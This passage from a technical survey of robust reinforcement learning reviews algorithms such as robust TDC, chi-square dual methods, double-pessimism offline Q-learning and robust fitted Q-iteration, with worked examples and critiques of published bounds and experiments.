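and an inexact region makes the factor larger. This is below 1 only if $\kappa<\frac12$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Since $\kappa\ge\gamma$, the theorem covers only discount factors below one half, at which a reward ten steps away has less than a thousandth of its immediate weight. The factor of two may come from the proof. At $\lambda=0$ with an exact region the update is the same as that of Tamar and colleagues, which contracts with factor $\kappa$, while the formula gives $2\kappa$.

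| Method | Region for nature's changes | Condition | Discount factor, if the process never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues | exact, from a model | $\kappa<1$ | any below 1, with $q<\hat p/\gamma$ |
| Roy and colleagues | exact | $\kappa<1$ | any below 1, with $q<\hat p/\gamma$ |
| Roy and colleagues | proxy | $\kappa^2+\gamma^2\beta^2<\frac12$ | below 0.71 |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | exact | $\kappa<\frac12$ | below 0.5 |

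Panaganti and Kalathil also show that the loss of the final policies is at most $2c\Delta/(1-c)^3$ times a constant that depends on how well the data cover the states. Here $\Delta$ is the largest error of the best linear fit to any policy's robust values. At $c=0.9$, the factor $2c/(1-c)^3$ is 1,800.

They found that their algorithm worked even when the condition on the discount factor was not met. They trained it on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot with default settings, then tested the policies with random actions mixed in and, for CartPole, with changes to the force, gravity and pole length. Over 100 runs, it consistently beat non-robust methods and did about as well as a robust method using deep neural networks. They used a ball as the uncertainty region. If its radius was the same at every state-action pair, the penalty was a constant, and the earlier doubts about where such gains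 come from apply here.

A fixed region also does not remove the minimisation over next states. Roy and colleagues point out that each update of their gradient methods includes a linear optimisation over a region with as many dimensions as there are states. If the region is an ellipsoid, a formula gives the solution, but the preparatory computation takes time polynomial in the number of states unless the designer has a low-dimensional approximation of the ellipsoid.

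### Minimising the projected error

Wang and Zou's linear method does not require the projected update to be a contraction. It measures how far the current value function is from being a fixed point of that update and reduces this error by gradient descent, instead of repeating the update. They use R-contamination, for which a single transition gives an unbiased target, as shown earlier. The task is policy evaluation, so the learner estimates the worst-case return of a given policy.

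The gradient needs a smooth function, but the lowest value of any state has kinks as the weights change. Wang and Zou replace it with a soft minimum, which in terms of rewards is

$$-\frac1\varrho\log\sum_{s}e^{-\varrho V(s)}.$$

This is below the true minimum by at most $(\log S)/\varrho$, where $S$ is the number of states, and the resulting error in the values is at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log S}{\varrho}.$$

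With 1,000 states, $\gamma=0.95$ and $R=0.2$, an error of at most 0.1 requires $\varrho\approx262$. A larger $\varrho$ makes the approximation closer but also makes it bend almost as sharply as the original function does at its kinks.

Writing $\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi$ for the smoothed robust update and $\Pi$ for the projection, the learner minimises

$$J(\theta)=\bigl\lVert\Pi\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi V_\theta-V_\theta\bigr\rVert^2,$$

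where the norm again weights states by how often they occur. The gradient contains a product of two averages over transitions, and multiplying two quantities from the same transition would give a biased estimate of it. Wang and Zou use a standard device from gradient temporal-difference learning. A second weight vector $\omega$ learns one of the averages on a faster timescale, and the update of $\theta$ multiplies this running estimate by quantities from the latest transition. They call the method robust TDC. Each step sums over all states to compute the soft minimum and its gradient, so the cost still grows with the size of the state space.

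In ordinary TDC the error is a convex function of the weights, and descent leads to its minimum. The soft minimum makes $J$ non-convex, so Wang and Zou prove only that the gradient tends to zero, with an average squared norm of order $(\log T)/\sqrt T$ after $T$ transitions. The weights approach a stationary point, which is a weaker guarantee than convergence to the optimal robust Q-function. The error $J$ may still be positive there. Even if $J$ is small, the values may be inaccurate, because without a contraction a value function can nearly satisfy the projected equation and be far from the true one. Accurate values for one policy are also not enough to determine which policy is best.

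The two-state example illustrates the second problem. Under R-contamination with $R=0.2$, each projected update multiplies a negative weight by 1.029. At $w=-10$, the estimated values are $-10$ and $-20$ instead of 0, but the projected error is small because the update would move the weight only to $-10.29$. In this case, descent on that error leads to $w=0$, whereas repeating the update makes the weight diverge.

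Wang and Zou compared robust TDC with ordinary TDC over 30 runs on a four-by-four FrozenLake grid. The squared gradient norm fell much faster for robust TDC, and ordinary TDC sometimes diverged when the training environment was very different from the test environment. Both methods seem to have been measured by the gradient of the robust objective, which would favour robust TDC because it is designed to reduce that gradient. The comparison also doesn't test whether the estimated values are correct.

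### Uncertainty sets designed for sampling

In *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues argue that earlier uncertainty sets become intractable as the number of states grows. According to Mandal and colleagues, Zhou's group also observed that the methods of Tamar, Roy, Panaganti and their co-authors explicitly or implicitly assume an oracle that approximately evaluates the robust update. Zhou's group instead chooses sets for which samples from the nominal model give an unbiased target. They use these targets in an actor-critic method, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and shifting the policy towards better actions.

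Their first set uses double sampling. The learner draws two or more next states from the same pair, and nature may reweight these draws within a stated distance of equal weights. The worst-case value is defined as the average result over all possible draws, so a single batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the minibatch methods described earlier, the same calculation is a biased estimate of a different quantity.

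In the running example with two draws, a chi-square radius of 0.16 lets nature put a weight of 0.7 on the worse draw. The resulting average is 5.68, which is the correct worst-case value for this milder set and corresponds to next-state probabilities of 0.264, 0.336 and 0.4. The same figure was too high for the ordinary chi-square set, whose worst-case value is 4.94.

The uncertainty set now depends on the number of draws. With two draws, nature can at most pick the worse one every time, which gives 4.45 in the running example. An outcome's probability can then rise from 0.01 to at most 0.0199. A designer who worries that a rare failure may become ten times as likely would need at least ten draws per update. The method also needs a simulator.

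The second set uses an integral probability metric (IPM), which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in their averages over a chosen class of functions. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) notes that TV and the Kantorovich metric, another name for the Wasserstein distance, are special cases for suitable classes. The convenient class here consists of weighted sums of the features with weights of length at most 1. The distance between $q$ and $p$ is then the length of the difference between their average feature vectors. If $V(s)=w_0+\psi(s)^\top w$ and nature can shift the average features by up to $\rho$ in any direction, the worst-case value is

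$$\mathbb{E}_p[V(s')]-\rho\,\lVert w\rVert.$$

The first term needs one sample, and the second depends only on the learner's weights. Computing the norm of a low-dimensional vector replaces the inner minimisation over all states.

The radius is now measured in the units of the features, so rescaling the features changes which distributions the set contains. Two distributions with the same average features are at distance zero, even if one includes rare disasters. As with Roy and colleagues' penalty, using the same radius everywhere leaves the policy of the exact solution unchanged.

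The penalty also affects the contraction, because changing the weights by a vector $x$ can change the penalty by up to $\rho\lVert x\rVert$, on top of the change in the mean. Mandal and colleagues report that a radius proportional to $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is sufficient for projected contraction. This factor is 0.053 at $\gamma=0.95$ and 0.010 at $\gamma=0.99$. They add that the policy guarantee also uses transition dominance, which no radius ensures uniformly for the usual chi-square and KL sets. For double sampling with two draws at $\gamma=0.95$, dominance would limit the weight on the worse draw to about 0.526.

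Under these conditions, Zhou and colleagues prove finite-time convergence to the optimal robust policy, up to function approximation error. They also report robust performance in several simulated robot environments in MuJoCo and in a navigation task with a real TurtleBot.

### Removing the square root from the chi-square dual

Mandal and colleagues keep the standard chi-square set, learn from a single trajectory and allow any discount factor below 1. They deal separately with the square root in the dual and the loss of contraction under projection.

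For the square root, they use the identity

$$\sqrt z=\min_{u>0}\Bigl\{\frac{z}{2u}+\frac u2\Bigr\},$$

where the minimum is at $u=\sqrt z$. For $z=9$, $u=3$ gives $1.5+1.5=3$, while $u=2$ gives 3.25. Substituting this into the chi-square dual, with $c=\sqrt{1+\delta}$, turns the worst-case value into

$$\max_{\eta,\;u>0}\Bigl\{\eta-\frac c2\Bigl(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(\eta-V(s'))_+^2\bigr]}{u}+u\Bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

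The nominal distribution now enters only through an average, so for fixed $\eta$ and $u$ one transition gives an unbiased estimate. In the running example, the best values are $\eta=16.26$ and $u=10.51$. Draws of 0, 5 and 10 then give $-2.95$, 4.10 and 8.59, which average 4.94, the correct worst-case value. With the square root, the one-draw estimates averaged 5.75 even at the correct $\eta$.

The objective is jointly concave in $\eta$ and $u$, so the learner can adjust both at the same speed. Let $x=(\eta-V(s'))_+$, where $s'$ is the observed next state. The slopes are then $1-cx/u$ for $\eta$ and $\frac c2(x^2/u^2-1)$ for $u$. Liang and colleagues instead need running averages that update faster to estimate a ratio of moments.

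The slopes contain $1/u$ and $1/u^2$, so they become unstable as $u$ approaches zero. Mandal and colleagues therefore require $u\ge\ell$ for a small positive floor $\ell$. This lowers the worst-case value by at most $c\ell/2$, and has no effect if the best $u$ is above the floor. In the running example, a floor of 0.1 changes nothing. The earlier method produced 0/0 for an action that always leads to a state worth 5. With the same floor, the worst-case value for that action is 4.993, which is too low by about 0.007, compared with the bound of 0.054.

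With many states, the learner cannot store $\eta$ and $u$ for every pair, so both also become functions of features. The dual variable $\eta$ is a weighted sum of features. The scale is $u=\ell+\chi^\top\Theta\chi$, where $\chi$ is a feature vector and the matrix $\Theta$ is positive semidefinite, so the second term is never negative. Keeping $\Theta$ positive semidefinite can take time cubic in the number of features. If the features are never negative, a weighted sum with non-negative weights takes much less computation, though it can represent fewer functions.

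### Frozen targets and the two stages

The learner divides the trajectory into $T$ blocks. At the start of block $t$ it freezes the current Q-function, clipped to the range of possible values, and computes a value function $V_t$ from it. The rest of the block has two stages.

1. The learner uses $N$ transitions to adjust the weights for $\eta$ and $u$ by gradient ascent against $V_t$, then averages the weights it has passed through.
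2. It freezes these averages and uses another $K$ transitions to fit the Q-function to the targets $r+\gamma\hat f$, where $\hat f$ is the expression in braces above evaluated at the observed next state. The resulting Q-function becomes the frozen one for the next block.

The scheme resembles fitted Q-iteration, which the next section applies to fixed datasets. While the target is frozen, both stages are standard estimation problems with a fixed solution. From one block to the next, the proof compares the new Q-function with the exact robust update of the old one. That update is a contraction for any $\gamma<1$, so the proof adds a projection error for each block and doesn't need the projected update to contract. Without projection errors, earlier errors shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ per block.

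This approach requires features that keep the approximation error $\mathcal E_Q$ small, where $\mathcal E_Q$ is the largest error that projection can make on the robust update of any clipped Q-function in the class. Being able to represent the robust Q-function itself is not enough to make $\mathcal E_Q$ small, because the learner also has to update other Q-functions before reaching it.

In the two-state example, the features represent the true values exactly, with $w=0$. Rewards are known to lie between $-1$ and 1, so the clip keeps values between $-20$ and 20. Suppose both stages are free of error and the learner starts from a negative weight. The weight grows in magnitude as before until the clip stops the value of B at $-20$, and the value of A settles at about $-11$. Freezing the target has prevented divergence, but both values are still far from the true value of 0. The robust update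 there is about $-13$ in both states, and the fit misses it by 7 in B, so $\mathcal E_Q$ is at least 7. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives an error bound of at least 139, which is uninformative because the clip already limits the error to 20.

Even starting at exactly zero may not help in this example, because the floor makes the first worst-case estimates slightly negative. Adding a constant feature would bring $\mathcal E_Q$ to zero, but with two features for two states, the approximation would then be equivalent to a full table.

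### What the error bound contains

Let $Q^*$ now be the robust Q-function. Mandal and colleagues prove that the expected largest error after $T$ blocks is at most

$$\gamma^T\lVert\hat Q_0-Q^*\rVert_\infty+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl\{\varepsilon_Q+\frac{\gamma}{\mu_\phi}\Bigl[\varepsilon_{\text{var}}+\mathcal E_\eta+\frac c2\Bigl(\mathcal E_u+\frac{\mathcal E_u^2}{\ell}\Bigr)+\frac{c\ell}{2}\Bigr]+\mathcal E_Q\Bigr\}.$$

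- The first term is what remains of the initial error. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 60 blocks, it is 0.2% of the original.
- $\varepsilon_Q$ is the sampling error from fitting the Q-function in stage 2, and shrinks like $1/(\ell\sqrt K)$.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{var}}$ is the sampling error from learning $\eta$ and $u$ in stage 1, and shrinks like $1/(\ell^2\sqrt N)$.
- $\mathcal E_\eta$ and $\mathcal E_u$ measure how well the features can represent the best dual variable and scale. More data do not reduce them.
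- $c\ell/2$ is the bias from the floor.
- $\mathcal E_Q$ is the projection error just described.

$\mu_\phi$ measures how well the data determine the Q-weights. In the tabular case, it is at most the fraction of time spent at the least-visited state-action pair. The bound divides by $\mu_\phi$ because all of the average error in the worst-case values might come from rarely seen combinations of features.

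Lowering the floor reduces its bias but increases both sampling errors and the term $\mathcal E_u^2/\ell$. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the floor has to be of order $\varepsilon$. In stage 1, $1/(\varepsilon^2\sqrt N)$ must also be of order $\varepsilon$, so $N$ must be of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The same calculation for stage 2 gives $K$ of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The number of blocks grows only logarithmically, so the total is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ up to logarithmic factors, and halving the error takes about 64 times as many transitions. This estimate holds only if the features are good enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$. With fixed features, the error may level off well above $\varepsilon$.

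The exponent of 6 is probably higher than necessary for many problems. It comes from allowing for the largest slopes possible when $u$ is at the floor. If next-state values vary enough to keep $u$ well above the floor, the slopes stay moderate, and a rate closer to the usual $\varepsilon^{-2}$ seems plausible, although nobody has proved it for this algorithm.

An accurate Q-function also gives a good policy. The greedy policy's worst-case return falls short of the optimum by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the Q-error, which is 20 times the error at $\gamma=0.9$.

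### Experiments with the chi-square method

The first experiment uses a small cliff-walking grid with tabular features, which introduce no approximation error. The reward is −0.01 for each step, −1 for falling off the cliff and 1 for reaching the goal. During training, the robot slips, moving in an unintended direction, with probability 0.1. The chi-square radius of 0.1 covers slip probabilities up to 0.195. Training uses 50,000 transitions per stage in each of 60 blocks, for 6 million transitions across all blocks.

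Mandal and colleagues compared the learned table with a nearly exact solution computed from the known model. The error fell during training and ended smaller with floors of 0.1 and 0.3 than with a floor of 1. The learned robust policy moved away from the cliff. Ordinary Q-learning did better near the training slip probability, while the robust learner stayed closer to the exact robust policy's performance as slips became more frequent. Mandal and colleagues computed the returns exactly from the model, so the policy comparison has no simulation noise.

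The theoretical bound is far too loose to explain these results. The grid has at least 48 state-action pairs, so $\mu_\phi$ is at most 1/48. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a floor of 0.1, the floor alone contributes at least 22 to the bound, although no Q-value can exceed 10 in magnitude.

The second experiment replaces the linear functions with neural networks. The task is to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright using three torques, and each non-zero torque acts in reverse with probability 0.1 during training. The chi-square radius of 0.25 covers reversal probabilities up to 0.25. All learners started from the same network, which had been trained for 150,000 steps with Double DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. One learner continued with Double DQN and two switched to the robust target. One of the two robust learners computed $\eta$ and $u$ as weighted sums of features from the frozen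 Q-network, and the other used separate networks for them.

| | Weighted sums for $\eta$ and $u$ | Separate networks for $\eta$ and $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in return over Double DQN at reversal probability 0.25 | 129 | 125 |
| 95% interval | 95 to 164 | 86 to 165 |

The differences were small at reversal probabilities of 0 and 0.05, and the robust method's advantage grew from 0.1 upwards. The comparison is fairly careful, since Mandal and colleagues chose the settings on five development seeds, reported results on ten others, and gave each branch the same number of Q-updates. However, each branch collected its own data after the split, so some of the difference may come from exploration. They also did not compare the method with other robust algorithms.

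The theorem does not cover this version, because the features change during training and the networks make the optimisation non-convex. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for neural-network critics under smoothness assumptions. In these bounds, the squared approximation error shrinks at the rate $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Halving the unsquared error therefore requires 32 times as many samples when $d = 3$, and about 4,000 times as many when $d = 10$.

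## Learning from a fixed dataset with pessimistic estimates

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more transitions from state-action pairs that the data hardly cover. A few lucky transitions can make a bad action look excellent, and taking the maximum over actions tends to select such overestimates. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from each Q-value, with larger penalties for rarely visited pairs. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this remedy for ordinary Q-learning, where the environment does not change after training.

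The penalty for scarce data shrinks to zero as visits accumulate. The worst case over an uncertainty set is also pessimistic, but it stays below the nominal mean no matter how much data the learner has.

### Why a robust offline learner needs both

Suppose a state has three actions. The risky action leads to states worth 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, as in the running example, and the safe action always leads to a state worth 6. The dataset contains 10,000 transitions for each of these two actions. The third action leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, but the dataset contains only four of its transitions, and by chance all four led to 10. The uncertainty set is chi-square with radius 0.16, and the data penalty is $10/\sqrt n$ for an action with $n$ transitions in the dataset.

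| Estimate | Risky | Safe | Rarely tried | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mean | 6.5 | 6 | 10 | rarely tried |
| Mean minus data penalty | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5 | risky |
| Worst case from observed frequencies | 4.94 | 6 | 10 | rarely tried |
| Worst case minus data penalty | 4.84 | 5.9 | 5 | safe |
| True worst-case value | 4.94 | 6 | 3 | safe |

Only both kinds of pessimism together select the right action, and increasing one doesn't make up for the lack of the other. A larger data penalty lowers the estimated values of the risky and safe actions equally, because they have the same number of visits. A larger chi-square radius leaves the third action's value at 10, because reweighting its four identical outcomes doesn't change their average.

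### Double-pessimism Q-learning

Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, subtract both penalties in one update:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta_n)\,Q(s,a)+\eta_n\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-\gamma\kappa_{s,a}(V)-b_n\bigr].$$

Here $b_n$ is the data penalty after $n$ visits, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for a changed environment. The only requirement on $\kappa$ is that, on average, $V(s')-\kappa_{s,a}(V)$ does not exceed the worst-case value. Zhang and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough for learning a robust policy, as long as it isn't too low.

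Their theory covers sets that limit how much the probabilities can change, as measured by some norm. For these sets, $\kappa$ is the radius times the spread of the state values, as in the formula from Kumar and colleagues given earlier. The version for tasks with $H$ steps goes through the dataset once and does the following at each transition.

1. It adds one to the visit count $n$ and sets the step size to $(H+1)/(H+n)$.
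2. It computes $\kappa$ from the current values and sets $b_n$ in proportion to $\sqrt{H^3/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.
3. It updates the Q-value.
4. It raises $V(s)$ to the largest Q-value in $s$ if that is higher than the stored value. Otherwise it leaves $V(s)$ unchanged.

With these step sizes, all past penalties combine to between one and two times the latest penalty, which is enough to cover the sampling error with high probability. Each stored value is then a lower bound on what the current policy can guarantee, so keeping the highest value is safe.

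The dataset has to cover only the state-action pairs that the optimal robust policy could visit under any model in the uncertainty set. The coefficient $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a pair under any such model and how often the pair occurs in the data. If the policy could spend 5% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, $C^*$ would be at least 50. When every state can be reached under some model in the set, the data must contain the optimal action in every state and can leave out only other actions.

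For discounted problems, the dataset is a single trajectory, and the number of transitions sufficient for a loss of $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}.$$

This matches ordinary offline Q-learning without variance reduction. The learner stores Q-values, state values and visit counts, on the order of $SA$ numbers in total.

### Doubts about the environment penalty

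The guarantee applies to the relaxed set, which allows negative probabilities. One step of the proof assumes that the penalised value cannot fall when next-state values rise, but this seems to be false once the set contains negative probabilities. With a TV radius of 0.6 in the running example, the formula gives $6.5-6=0.5$, and raising the top value from 10 to 11 lowers the result to $7-6.6=0.4$. We can therefore rely on the theorem only when the radius is small enough to keep every probability non-negative.

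Zhang and colleagues also propose a chi-square version that estimates the standard deviation from two transitions, and they describe its penalty estimate as unbiased. But the square root makes the penalty too small on average. In the running example, the penalty averages 1.16 instead of 1.56, so the estimated worst-case value averages 5.34 instead of 4.94. This violates their requirement that the estimate be a lower bound.

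Their main experiments use Garnet problems, which are randomly generated MDPs. The smallest has 20 states and 30 actions, and each action can lead to any state. They removed the behaviour policy's least likely actions from the data and drew a separate radius between 0.1 and 0.5 for each pair. Over datasets of 1,000 to 20,000 transitions, their double-pessimism learner came closer to the optimal robust value than a learner with only the data penalty. In a separate test on two other Garnet problems, the learner with both penalties did best, those with one came next, and plain Q-learning did worst.

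These results support combining the penalties, but the experimental settings are far from those in the theory. The uncertainty sets limit the change in each probability, and even the smallest radius, 0.1, exceeds the average next-state probability of 0.05. The paper's list of closed forms also swaps the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ formulas, so it is unclear which penalty the experiments used. The data penalty had a constant of 0.0001, which makes the penalty about 0.3 at the first visit, while values can reach 20. A constant of 1 would make it about 3,000. With the step size given for discounted problems, each of the first 150 visits to a state-action pair would replace at least 90% of the old estimate, and the largest dataset averages only 33 visits per pair.

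Zhang and colleagues also report better average performance on MountainCar and CartPole with perturbed physical parameters. In these experiments, they used the same radius for every state-action pair. As shown earlier, a uniform penalty of this kind does not change the exact solution's policy, so the gains probably come from finite training or from the way episodes end.

### Pessimism with an estimated model

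Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, estimate the transition model from the dataset and plan on it with a KL uncertainty set. In every sweep, they solve the scalar dual, subtract a data penalty and replace negative results with zero, and the update is still a contraction.

Their penalty is proportional to

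$$\frac{1}{\sigma(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\hat P_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},$$

up to logarithms and a cap at the largest possible value. Here $\sigma$ is the KL radius, $N$ is the number of visits, and $\hat P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive observed frequency. The product $\hat P_{\min}N$ is simply the number of times that the rarest observed next state occurred. If a pair has 10,000 visits but one of its next states appeared only once, the penalty is as large as after a single visit. This reflects the sensitivity of KL sets to rare outcomes.

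Shi and Chi also use a milder coverage coefficient, which counts the optimal policy's share of time at a pair only up to $1/S$. Suppose there are 100 states, the policy spends half its time at one pair, and that pair makes up 1% of the data. The plain ratio is 50, but the clipped ratio is 1. The sufficient number of transitions is of order

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{P_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2},$$

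for small enough $\varepsilon$, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability under the optimal robust policy. For radii near $\log(1/P_{\min})$, they proved a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of only $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Shi and Chi's bound depends less strongly on the discount factor than the bound for double-pessimism Q-learning, but it also depends on $P_{\min}$ and the radius $\sigma$. With $\gamma=0.95$, $P_{\min}=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, it is $1.6\times10^9$ in units of $SC^*/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $3.2\times10^6$ for the model-free method. The uncertainty sets and coverage coefficients differ, so these figures don't show that the model-free method needs less data. Zhang and colleagues omit the radius from Shi and Chi's bound in their own comparison.

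The model-free method's memory saving is also limited to learners that read the data as a stream and discard them. A learner that already stores its dataset can always store the observed counts in no more space. For the smallest Garnet problem, even a full transition model has $20\times20\times30=12{,}000$ entries, fewer than the 20,000 transitions in the largest dataset.

After Shi and Chi, *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also combined the two kinds of pessimism. According to Zhang and colleagues, that method needs an estimated model and must solve a non-rectangular robust problem, which is NP-hard in general.

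### Robust fitted Q-iteration

All of these methods keep a separate entry for each state-action pair. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline method for large state spaces, instead freezes the current Q-function, computes a target for every transition in the dataset, and fits the next Q-function to the targets by least squares. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) develops a robust version for total variation (TV) uncertainty sets.

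They assume a "fail state", such as a fallen robot, that gives no reward and that the learner can never leave. Since rewards are never negative, this state has the lowest value, zero. The worst-case value for a TV radius of $\sigma$ is then

$$\max_\eta\Bigl\{(1-\sigma)\eta-\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(\eta-V(s'))_+\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Solving this separately for every state-action pair is impossible in a large problem. Panaganti and colleagues replace the numbers $\eta$ with one function $g(s,a)$, such as a neural network, and repeat two steps.

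1. Choose $g$ to minimise the average of $(g(s,a)-V(s'))_+-(1-\sigma)g(s,a)$ over the dataset.
2. Fit the next Q-function to the targets $r+\gamma\bigl[(1-\sigma)g(s,a)-(g(s,a)-V(s'))_+\bigr]$.

A single regression can replace all the separate problems because its loss is the average of their losses. If $g$ could be any function and the data were unlimited, minimising the average would minimise every term. The best $g(s,a)$ is the $(1-\sigma)$-quantile of the next-state values, so step 1 is a quantile regression. In the running example with radius 0.2, that quantile is 10. Next states worth 0, 5 and 10 contribute $-2$, 3 and 8 to the target. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 4.5, the correct worst-case value.

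The learner no longer needs several draws from the same pair, but $g$ must generalise between similar pairs. In a continuous problem, each pair may occur only once. A very flexible $g$ could then match every observed next-state value exactly, and the bracket would become $(1-\sigma)V(s')$. Its average in the running example is 5.2, the same overestimate that results from a TV set centred on one draw. Limiting the flexibility of $g$ reduces this overestimate, as repeated draws did in the simulator methods.

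### Guarantee and data coverage

Panaganti and colleagues proved that, after $K$ rounds on $N$ transitions, the worst-case return of the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt C\,\bigl(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}+\gamma\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{16}{\sigma(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,L}{N}}$$

with high probability. The errors $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ measure how well the chosen functions can represent the robust updates and the dual functions, and $L$ is essentially the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. For a loss of $\varepsilon$, apart from the approximation errors, $N$ has to be of order $CL/(\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$. The paper itself states a power of 4 instead of 6, but for a loss of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

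The factor $1/\sigma$ suggests that the problem gets harder as the radius shrinks, which is odd because it also approaches the ordinary non-robust problem. The factor comes from letting $g$ take values up to $2/(\sigma(1-\gamma))$, although the quantile never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. Restricting $g$ to that smaller range would probably remove the factor.

$\sqrt C$ bounds the ratio of how often any policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The bound must hold for every policy, not just the optimal one, because the algorithm has no penalty to steer it away from actions with little data. With a ratio of 10, $\gamma=0.9$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $L=20$, the last term falls below 1 only after about $2\times10^{14}$ transitions.

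On the other hand, the condition involves only the nominal model. The worst-case model shifts probability to the fail state, whose value the learner already knows. No other next state becomes more likely, so the worst-case model does not lead the learner to other states that the nominal model rarely reaches.

### Control experiments

Panaganti and colleagues tested the method on CartPole and on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah. The datasets had 100,000 transitions for CartPole and a million for each robot. On CartPole, when a random action replaced the chosen one 40% of the time, the robust policy earned 75% more reward than the policy from ordinary fitted Q-iteration. The table gives approximate returns for the robots.

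| Change in the test environment | Robust | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 5,500 | 4,300 |

The two methods performed about equally under changes to Hopper's actuator range or thigh stiffness, or to Half-Cheetah's damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the data were not representative enough for those parameters.

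The gains are large, but the uncertainty set may not explain them. These simulators are deterministic, so the exact TV worst-case value is $(1-\sigma)V(s')$, and robustness only lowers the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\sigma)$, as with R-contamination. Panaganti and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ and chose the radius $\sigma$ by grid search, usually 0.5, which gives a discount factor of 0.495. The natural comparison would be ordinary fitted Q-iteration with that discount factor. Errors in the dual network may also contribute, since they lower the target most where the network predicts poorly.

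The implementation also includes a form of data pessimism that the theorem lacks. It builds on Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning, which considers only actions similar to those in the dataset. The ordinary learner in the comparison has the same restriction, so the restriction doesn't explain the difference between the two learners. It may explain why both work without data on every policy.

### Extensions to other sets and other data

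*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) replaces the radius with a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of divergence, as Yang and colleagues did for trajectories. For a family of divergences that includes chi-square and KL, the dual then depends on the nominal distribution only through an average, so the same two regressions work. The error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, but the data must now cover every policy under every model that the inner minimisation can select.

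The second algorithm, for TV penalties, combines the dataset with new transitions the learner collects from the nominal environment. The dataset only has to cover the states and actions that the optimal robust policy visits under the nominal model, because the learner can explore the rest itself.

| Method | Policies the data must cover | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Shi and Chi | optimal robust policy | all in the uncertainty set |
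| Panaganti and colleagues, TV radius | every policy | nominal |
| Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, dataset only | every policy | all that nature may choose |
| Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, dataset and new transitions | optimal robust policy | nominal |

The regression is harder when the dual has an average inside a nonlinear function, as the KL dual with a fixed radius does, because a loss computed from one recorded next state per state-action pair is then biased. *DR-SAC* (2025), an actor-critic method, learns one dual function for all pairs. It also trains a generative model of the transitions to supply extra next states, so it is not model-free.

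*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses dual regression for several learners that gather data as they interact. It bounds the average error over the visited pairs, not the error at each pair. The average can be small even when the error at a rare pair is large, so coverage conditions are still necessary.

### Bounded likelihood ratios

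In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) use an uncertainty set in which the probability of each next state can rise or fall by at most a factor of $\Lambda\ge1$. The designer can choose $\Lambda$ separately for each state-action pair. The set can also account for unrecorded information that influenced the decisions in the data, such as a doctor's impression of a patient.

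Nature multiplies the probabilities of the lowest outcomes by $\Lambda$ and divides the rest by $\Lambda$. For the probabilities to add up to 1, the lowest outcomes must make up a fraction $\tau=1/(\Lambda+1)$ of the nominal distribution. The worst-case value is therefore

$$\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[V(s')]+\Bigl(1-\frac1\Lambda\Bigr)\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau[V(s')],$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$, the conditional value at risk, is the average of the lowest fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. In the running example with $\Lambda=2$, the lowest third consists of 0.2 of probability at value 0 and 0.133 at value 5, which average 2. The worst-case value is $0.5\times6.5+0.5\times2=4.25$.

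To estimate CVaR from single transitions, Bennett and colleagues first fit the $\tau$-quantile $\beta(s,a)$ of the next-state values by quantile regression. They then use

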